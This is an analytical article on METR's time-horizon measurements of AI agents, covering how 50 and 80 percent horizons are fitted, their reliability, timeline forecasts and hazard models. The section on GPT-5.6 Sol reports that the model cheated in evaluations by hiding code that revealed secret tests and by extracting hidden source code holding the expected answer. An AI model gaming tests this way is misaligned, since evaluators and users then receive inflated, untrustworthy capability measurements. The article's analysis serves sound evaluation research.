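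The delay for Claude Mythos Preview is harder to determine because METR gives its 50 percent horizon only as at least 16 hours. With an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, the ratio is at least 5.2 and the delay at least 2.4 doublings. If the true 50 percent horizon were 30 hours, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, nearly as long as Opus 4.5's. The 80 percent figure is also somewhat uncertain. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as 4 hours, which would lower the minimum delay to two doublings.

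In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap by another method. Using five sets of tasks, they estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, then converted difficulty into human time using METR's task lengths. The best recent models in their data had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of three.

Their method may exaggerate how steeply success falls with task length, because on METR's tasks they counted a model as successful if it passed at least half of its attempts, so a 60 percent success rate was recorded as a pass. The 80 percent horizon also varied with the kind of work, from about 1.1 hours on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, to 20 minutes on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

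The table gives the delay in months for each pair of horizons.

| Horizons | 50% | 80% | Doublings | D = 89 days | D = 4 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BRIDGE*, best recent models | About 2 h | About 40 min | 1.6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 2.2 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 2.5 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
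| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 2.4 | At least 7 | At least 9 | At least 17 |

Liu and colleagues estimate that the 50 percent horizon doubles about every six months. At that rate, their figures would put the delay between crossing a threshold at 50 percent and crossing it at 80 percent at nine or ten months. They give the doubling time for the 80 percent horizon as about six months in one place and about seven in another.

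METR's results allow a rough check of the formula, using o3. METR added o3 to its chart in April 2025, with a 50 percent horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 had the longest 50 percent horizon METR had measured, but its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. By May 2026, Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was well past 1 hour 32 minutes. The delay between reaching o3's horizon at 50 percent and at 80 percent was therefore between about 8 and 13 months. The formula predicts six months if horizons double every 89 days, nine if they double every four months and 15 if they double every seven months, so only the nine-month prediction fits. This is one case, and the dates are when METR published its results, which can be weeks after a model's release.

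These calculations use horizons that METR published up to May 2026. In November METR released updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful. When the formula is applied to the new results, both horizons should come from the same set of tasks, because a different mix can change the slope.

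### When the slope changes

The delay formula assumes that later models will have the same slope as today's. If the slope changes, the delay depends on the later model's slope, b. After a time T, the 50 percent horizon has grown to h50 × 2^(T/D), and the later model's 80 percent horizon is that figure divided by 4^(1/b). Setting this 80 percent horizon equal to today's h50 gives T = 2D/b.

If the doubling time is four months, the delay after Opus 4.5 between crossing a threshold at 50 percent and crossing it at 80 percent would be 14 months if the slope stayed at 0.585, eight months if it steepened to 1, and 16 months if it flattened to 0.5. While the slope is steepening, the 80 percent horizon grows faster than the 50 percent horizon.

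The slope seems to have moved in both directions within a year. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, but the 80 percent horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with o3, which fell below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80 percent.

The 80 percent horizon then jumped from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart less than five months later. That is 2.8 doublings, which should have taken 11 months at a doubling time of four months. If Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon was exactly 16 hours, growth in that horizon accounts for 1.7 of the doublings and a steeper slope for the other 1.1. Some of the steepening is probably not real, because METR changed its task suite in January and in March corrected the error that had made its curves too shallow. Even so, a rule-maker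 who had used Opus 4.5's slope to plan for the 80 percent crossing would have had less than half the expected time.

OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks suggest that the slope of success against task length flattened between March and October 2026. Its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Since the second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, the difference in odds between the groups gives the slope, which was about 1 in March and 0.66 in October. The task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time would therefore have been two doublings shorter than the 50 percent length in March, and three doublings shorter in October. These slopes are uncertain because they rest on only two groups of tasks, and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths.

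The date of the 50 percent crossing is also uncertain. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is 3.6 doublings, slightly wider than the gap between Opus 4.5's 50 and 80 percent horizons. Uncertainty about a single model can therefore shift a crossing date by as much as the choice between 50 and 80 percent.

### Forecasts that depend on the bar

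The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company will have an automated coder, meaning that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To predict that date, the forecasters estimated how long a task the system would have to complete at an 80 percent success rate. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of that task length from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

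Projecting Mythos Preview's horizons forward from May 2026 shows how the reliability bar and the required task length affect when a threshold is crossed. The projection assumes a constant doubling time of four months and uses METR's figure of 167 working hours to a month. The model's 50 percent horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound, so the dates in the 50 percent column would be earlier if its horizon was longer.

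| Required task length | At 50 percent | At 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One month | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year | September 2028 | June 2029 |
| Three years | March 2029 | December 2029 |

Lowering the required reliability from 80 to 50 percent brings each date forward by at least nine months. Cutting the required task length from three years to one brings it forward by about six. The doubling time matters more than either. With around ten doublings to go, Kokotajlo's change from five and a half months to four brings the date forward about 15 months. He made both changes in the same update, and his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

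That median is about a year earlier than the table's date for one-year tasks at 80 percent, because the group's model also allows growth to accelerate. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says that changing a single parameter, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Kwa's own extrapolation, for month-long tasks at 50 percent, used the older doubling time of six to seven months and gave 2030, roughly three years later than the table.

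Forecasts also become ambiguous when readers lose track of which success rate they use. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). At Opus 4.5's ratio of 50 percent to 80 percent horizon, 24 hours at 50 percent corresponds to about 2 hours 15 minutes at 80 percent, which Mythos Preview had passed by May. At o3's smaller ratio, it corresponds to more than five hours, which Mythos Preview had not reached. By March, after METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

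Naam reports a later estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50 percent horizon, Opus 4.5's ratio between the two horizons would put the 80 percent horizon at about three to four hours. Naam thinks such figures are far too high for real research. He also argues that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A longer doubling time would proportionally lengthen the delay between crossing a threshold at 50 percent and crossing it at 80 percent.

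The AI Futures Project has since relied less on horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI researcher better than the best human teams would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their largest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If such a speed-up halved the horizon's doubling time from four months to two, an 80 percent threshold would be crossed seven months after a 50 percent threshold on Opus 4.5's curve, instead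 of 14.

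## How far can the 80 percent figures be trusted?

Every delay in the previous section came from the gap between two horizons, and METR reads both off the same fitted curve rather than measuring the 80 percent horizon separately. The 80 percent figure therefore depends partly on results from tasks much harder and much easier than those it describes. It also depends on choices about which curve to fit, how to estimate human completion times and how to treat cheating, which competent analysts make differently.

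### Two parameters for the whole curve

The curve has only two parameters, the 50 percent horizon h and the slope b, and the 80 percent horizon, h × 4^(−1/b), depends on both. As a result, Thomas Kwa points out in a piece for METR, an agent can improve on very hard tasks and end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon.

An agent's estimated 80 percent horizon can fall even if the agent has not become worse at tasks of any length. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, which puts its 80 percent horizon at 15 minutes. A new version does just as well on short tasks and succeeds more often on eight-hour ones. A two-parameter curve can't rise only for long tasks, so the best fit might have a 50 percent horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Predicted success on eight-hour tasks then rises from 11 to 30 percent, but the 80 percent horizon falls to 12 minutes.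 A similar effect may explain why the 80 percent horizon grew by only two minutes between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 while the 50 percent horizon more than doubled.

Kwa regards the 80 percent figure as an afterthought. He would rather use a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, with the condition that success never rises as tasks get longer. When he wrote this in January 2026, METR had not switched because it wanted a method that readers could easily understand and had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Reproducing its results already takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly to calculate confidence intervals. Kwa recommends a spline to anyone who wants horizons at higher success rates and has enough tasks.

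### How failures on easy tasks bend the curve

Results on easy tasks also affect the estimate for hard ones. In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

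METR fits the curve with logistic regression, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9 percent chance of success on a trivial task and the agent fails, the penalty is as large as for ten results predicted at 50 percent. Flattening the whole curve reduces this penalty but shortens the 80 percent horizon. For the strongest agents, it also lengthens the 50 percent horizon, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at long durations.

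The error that METR corrected in March 2026 had also flattened the curves. METR's software used regularisation, a common statistical technique, to penalise steep slopes, and the penalty was strong enough to distort the results. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The penalty had generally made 80 percent horizons too short, especially for earlier models.

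Barry then tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve. One let success level off at 99.5 percent, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would change the curve less. Another averaged success rates over tasks of similar length instead of using a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered METR's 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and as much as doubled its 80 percent horizons.

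To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the omitted results. METR's own type of curve, with a single slope for all models, predicted them best. He concluded that estimating a separate slope for each model isn't worth the noise it adds.

When all models share one slope, the 80 percent horizon is the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon for each of them, so it adds no information about any one model. On METR's figures in the previous section, the gap between the two horizons ranged from 2.2 to 3.4 doublings across models. Some of that variation may then be noise in the slope estimates.

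### Errors in the human times

Errors in METR's task lengths also affect its horizons. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual human times fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but many tasks have only one or two.

If the suite lists a two-hour task as taking 30 minutes, an agent's failures on it count as failures on a fairly short task, which makes the 80 percent horizon too low. The longest recorded task times are probably overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data tend to be, and this inflates the 50 percent horizons of the strongest agents.

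Barry estimated the size of the problem by adding more random error to the task lengths, watching how the horizons changed, and extending the trend back to zero error. With METR's usual curve, this cut Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 36 percent and raised its 80 percent horizon by 9 percent. For recent models generally, he suggests that the 80 percent horizon should perhaps be about 20 percent longer, but he can't rule out anything from no change to a 50 percent increase.

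The extrapolation may also correct too much. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same technique to another quantity calculated from METR's data. It shows that the technique cannot distinguish noisy readings of a true value from educated guesses around which the true values scatter, and that it over-corrects when the values are guesses. METR's task lengths include both human timings and researchers' guesses, so the right adjustment is hard to determine.

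The table shows how these choices affect the figures for one model, Opus 4.6. The horizons come from Barry's note, though some are calculated by reversing a percentage change he reports. The last column uses the previous section's formula with a doubling time of four months.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Delay from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12 h | About 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 13 months |
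| METR's curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | About 51 min | 8.4 | 12 months |
| METR's curve, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 | 10 months |
| Shared slope | About 8 h 20 min | About 1 h 36 min | 5.2 | 10 months |
| Success capped at 99.5%, corrected for noise | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 | 9 months |

Most of the alternatives bring the two horizons closer together, so the 14-month delay calculated for Opus 4.5, whose curve was about as flat, is probably several months too long.

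### Tasks of the same length that are not equally hard

A better-known criticism is that METR's 80 percent horizons are far too long. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. In his model, a task's difficulty for AI depends on its length plus a random amount specific to that task. The random amounts were large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

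When tasks of the same length vary this much, "80 percent success" can mean 80 percent on the typical task or 80 percent on average. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks that each take a person half an hour, and its success rates are 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. It succeeds 80 percent of the time on the typical (median) task, but its average success rate is only 69 percent, because the easy tasks can't go above 100 percent to make up for the hard ones. To average 80 percent, it would need shorter tasks. At a 50 percent bar, the easy and hard tasks balance out and the two definitions agree.

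Moss argues that the average matters in practice and that METR's figures are close to the typical value. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he calculates an 80 percent horizon of about 21 minutes on the typical definition and less than one minute on the average definition. METR reported about 15 minutes. Overall, Moss estimates that the two definitions differ by roughly a factor of ten.

Researchers working with METR agreed in the comments that the average is the right definition but said METR's method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, without calculating what a task of typical difficulty would be. For one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, the researchers compared METR's figure of 42 minutes with Moss's typical figure of about 110 and his average figure of about 5.

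One statistician had done a similar analysis using the average definition, and his 80 percent horizons for the best recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had included tasks whose lengths were only estimates, so errors in the estimates looked like differences in difficulty. Moss agreed that this could explain the disagreement, but he still doubted that METR's figure corresponds to either definition. He also thought that any 80 percent horizon calculated from the available data would depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

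METR has the better of the argument about the factor of ten. A curve fitted to the pass rate at each length estimates average success, which is what Moss wants. But his analysis is a useful warning to anyone who reads an 80 percent horizon as a promise about each task, since an agent can average 80 percent while failing some of the tasks nearly every time. (The next section examines how often that happens.)

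### A flat stretch where many 80 percent horizons lie

A later reanalysis also allows for unequal difficulty and doesn't appear to reproduce Moss's gap. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline shared by all the models. In a second version, they also gave each task and each family of tasks its own difficulty, and averaged over that variation to get the success rate at each task length.

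They split the task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, some of which tested the 80 percent horizon directly. Both versions did better than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's usual method on 11. For most individual models, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

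The improvement came mainly from models with 50 percent horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves were nearly the same as the shared-slope curve. If unequal task difficulty shortened these models' 80 percent horizons tenfold, a method that allows for such differences should have produced a very different curve.

The spline raises another problem for 80 percent horizons. As an earlier section explained, difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. METR's 80 percent horizons for o3 (20 minutes), GPT-5 (25 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (27 minutes) all lie in that range. Where success hardly changes with task length, a small error in the success rate corresponds to a large error in the horizon. If an agent's success rate fell from 82 percent at 2 minutes to 78 percent at 30 minutes, its 80 percent horizon would be somewhere in the middle, and a change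 of two percentage points could move it to either end. This problem isn't visible in METR's curve, which slopes steadily through that range.

### Three horizons for one model

How METR scores the runs can matter more than which curve it fits to them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. The cheating was the kind of reward hacking described earlier. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

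METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

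Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who has to rely on the agent's work, because the agent did not do what the task required. For someone worried about what the agent could do, the resulting figure may be too low, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success almost certainly gives too high a figure.

The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. That is larger than the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons of any model in the previous section. METR published no 80 percent horizon for Sol, but it would have depended on the same scoring decision, because rescoring the runs changes the curve used to calculate both horizons.

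METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### How few tasks hold up the long end

Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used for most of 2026 take a person 16 hours or more. The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out a similar shortage in the original suite, which had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025. Expanding the suite helped only briefly, and in its February 2026 progress report METR (2026) described the larger version as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed most of its tasks.

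With so few tasks, a handful can change a result. About 15 percent of the suite is public, including all five of its machine-learning exercises from RE-Bench. When Barry removed the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done so well on those five exercises. One of them involves training a small chat model, and Opus 4.6 passed it every time, while Opus 4.5 had never passed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. Removing the public tasks also tended to shorten recent models' 80 percent horizons.

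METR's confidence intervals reflect part of this uncertainty. Expanding the suite cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 percent and lowered that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. Kwa says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is three and a half hours or six and a half. The intervals leave out some sources of error, including errors in the human times.

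The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November should help with the shortage, but Newsroom America describes the new tasks' lengths as estimates, which are noisier than human timings. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. A method that assumes a straight line would miss any further flat stretch there.

### Which comparisons survive

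The long-run trend is the most reliable result. Kwa argues that METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even fairly large errors in them barely affect the estimated rate of growth. Reanalyses support him. Moss's method, which disagrees sharply with METR about the 80 percent horizon, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. On the same suite, METR's own figure for models released since 2023 is 131 days, also about 4.3 months. Nguyen and Fithian rated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, their ratings matched METR's horizons almost exactly. So METR's chart probably tracks progress well even where its minutes and hours are inaccurate.

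It is harder to establish whether progress is accelerating. Kwa reports a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR's time estimates for the longest tasks are consistently too high or consistently too low, METR could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Moss found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit METR's data equally well but lead to very different forecasts. On the typical definition, his average forecast date for an 80 percent success rate on month-long tasks is February 2029 with steady growth and February 2028 with one form of acceleration. On the average definition, the dates are October 2030 and January 2029.

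METR bases its expectations for higher success rates on the similar growth of the 50 and 80 percent horizons, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve, so they grow at the same rate unless its slope changes. Their similar growth shows that the slope has not changed much over the years, but it is little evidence about success rates of 95 or 99 percent, where the curve itself is in doubt.

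Comparisons between individual models are reliable only when the gap is large. Kwa notes that errors partly cancel when METR compares two models on the same tasks, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, but he still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead. By that standard, the difference between the 80 percent horizons of GPT-5 (25 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (27 minutes) is too small to be meaningful. The jump to 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview is probably real. Even if Opus 4.5's figure should have been 42 minutes, as the replies to Moss suggest, Mythos Preview's horizon is more than four times as long, a larger gap than the twofold change Barry got by switching curves.

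## Do agents fail at random or on the same tasks every time?

An agent with an average success rate of 80 percent might fail each task one time in five, or it might always fail the same fifth of its tasks. If the failures are random and someone can reliably recognise a good result, allowing three attempts per task would raise the success rate to about 99 percent. If the agent always fails the same tasks, more attempts would leave the rate at 80 percent.

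Real agents fall between these extremes. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of this length are close to the model's 50 percent horizon.

The table compares this pattern with the two extremes for an agent that succeeds half the time overall. It assumes that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, and that a reliable check picks out any successful attempt.

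| Pattern | Two runs both succeed | At least one of three succeeds | Limit with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin flip | 25% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-5's pattern | 42% | 63% | 67% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half always fail | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Retries would therefore help GPT-5 only a little. "Always" is also based on only a few attempts. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, and an agent with a true success rate of 90 percent on each task in a set would pass all six runs on about half of them.

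### How often repeated runs agree

Across METR's suite, agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that when a model attempted the same task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83 percent of cases. If runs were independent and success depended only on task length, the figure would be about 60 percent. Extra runs of the same task therefore add less evidence than they seem to.

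Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25 percent of the tasks.

The drop from 61 to 25 percent is a sign of unreliability, but GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and much worse on others. If every task had the same 61 percent chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2 percent of the time (0.61^8).

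Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the consistency of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. A task's consistency score is 1 if all five attempts have the same result, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. Consistency remained low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks, although accuracy had risen considerably.

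Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs vary more. The scoring may also explain part of the pattern, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score. A weak model can therefore score well by failing every difficult task each time.

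These results seem to conflict with the 83 percent agreement on METR's suite, but METR's data include many tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for a given model, and any model will be consistent on those. Among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, about a third gave mixed results. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues may also make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use, because the researchers turned off random sampling of the models' output where they could.

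An agent that fails on the same tasks every time can still be very useful to someone who knows which tasks those are. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then checked whether successes had higher ratings than failures. On τ-bench, newer models have generally become better at telling successes from failures. On GAIA they have not noticeably improved, and some of the newest are worse.

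### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Repeated runs show whether an agent's results vary between attempts, but not why agents fail more often on longer tasks. One possibility is that a longer task gives the agent more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet, stays the same throughout. Similarly, a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted.

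If the hazard is constant, the agent's 50 percent horizon is also its half-life, measured in human time. An agent with an 8-hour half-life succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks, a quarter of 16-hour tasks and an eighth of 24-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For any success rate p:

horizon at p = h50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This would happen if a task consisted of many steps, each with its own independent chance of failure, and the agent had to get all of them right. It would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both. Ord thought this suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

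The formula worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's 2025 paper. Its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, so a constant hazard implies an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Across the models Ord looked at, an exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one parameter instead of two. He judged this by comparing the plots and called for a formal statistical test.

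The formula does much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. It predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes from the model's 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, but the reported figure was 27 minutes. Alternative fits double some 80 percent horizons, but even doubling would leave Opus 4.5 well short of 93 minutes.

The table compares a constant hazard with a METR-style curve, both for an agent with an 8-hour 50 percent horizon. The METR-style curve has a slope of 0.585, the value calculated earlier for Opus 4.5.

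| | Constant hazard | METR's curve, slope 0.585 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent horizon | 7 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 90 percent horizon | 1 hour 13 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 2.6 hours | 45 minutes |
| 50 percent horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 25% | 40% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 3% | 28% |

The two curves give the same success rate for 8-hour tasks, but a company that needed 99 percent reliability could give the agent 7-minute tasks according to one curve and almost nothing according to the other. For week-long tasks, METR's curve gives the higher success rate, at more than one in four.

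The choice of curve also affects how much later models reach a given time horizon when the required success rate is 99 percent instead of 50 percent. With a doubling time of four months, the delay would be about two years if the hazard is constant and 45 months on Opus 4.5's curve.

### Why Ord changed his mind

Ord withdrew his proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton (2026) had persuaded him by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. As a task goes on, the hazard stays constant if the curve's shape parameter is 1, falls if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1.

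Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model he tested. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while the people who had attempted METR's tasks had a value of about 0.37. On this reading, agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, and this effect is stronger for people.

Suppose an agent with a shape of 0.6 and a person with a shape of 0.37 both have a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours. The agent would succeed on 92 percent of 15-minute tasks and the person on 83 percent. On 40-hour tasks, the agent would succeed 16 percent of the time and the person 28 percent. Hamilton found no sign that larger models had a more human-like shape, and progress had come from lowering the hazard throughout the task.

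Hamilton urges caution about these results because he had to estimate two related quantities from limited data. He also could not separate the effect of task length from the effect of difficulty, since longer tasks in METR's suite are usually harder. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven others.

The two curves are nearly identical for success rates between 20 and 80 percent but differ greatly at higher ones. According to Ord, the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's type of curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but he considers 99 percent horizons very uncertain.

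### How easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard

Ord mentioned a different explanation for an apparently falling hazard in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Some tasks may be harder than others of the same length, as Moss's analysis also found, so the hazard can seem to fall across the whole suite even if it is constant within every task.

For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on about 36 percent of 8-hour tasks and 25 percent of 16-hour tasks. About 64 percent of runs fail in the first 8 hours, but only 30 percent of the remaining runs fail in the next 8. The failure rate falls because almost all the runs that survive 8 hours are on the easier tasks, not because the agent gets better as it works.

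Zhao's November 2026 preprint proves that if METR's curve has a slope of 1 or less, a constant hazard that differs from task to task can reproduce it exactly, and so can a hazard that rises within each task. A curve with a slope of 0.8, for instance, could come from any within-task shape of 0.8 or more. Better data on single attempts could not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same curve. Hamilton's results therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

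Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish the explanations. In Zhao's model, if S(t) is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length t, and k is the shape of the hazard within the task, then:

chance that two runs both succeed = S(2^(1/k) × t)

With a constant hazard, k is 1. Succeeding twice at a one-hour task is then as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task, because the agent faces two hours of risk either way. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are easier than one two-hour run. When k is 2, two one-hour runs are as hard as a single run of about 1 hour 25 minutes.

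At the 50 percent horizon, with a slope of 0.8, the three possibilities give:

| Hazard within each task | Shape k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slightly | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 50% | 43% |

If the overall curve stays the same, the chance that an agent succeeds twice on the same task goes up with k. A higher k means that success falls more steeply with length within each task, so the tasks must differ more in difficulty to produce the same overall curve. The agent's failures then occur more often on the same tasks.

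### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied this test to METR's public data on individual runs, using 33 models on the original suite and 20 on the expanded one. He found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the strongest models, those with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes, most results pointed to a rising one. On the expanded suite, his estimate for Opus 4.5 implies that two runs at its 50 percent horizon would both succeed about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 36 percent under a constant hazard.

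The table shows how many of the strongest models had a 95 percent confidence interval entirely on the side of a rising hazard.

| Runs included | Original suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of 4 hours or less | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

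The last row shows a serious weakness in the result, which disappears from the expanded suite when Zhao leaves out tasks whose lengths are estimates, and he doesn't know why. The two suites also share 155 tasks, so they do not independently confirm the result.

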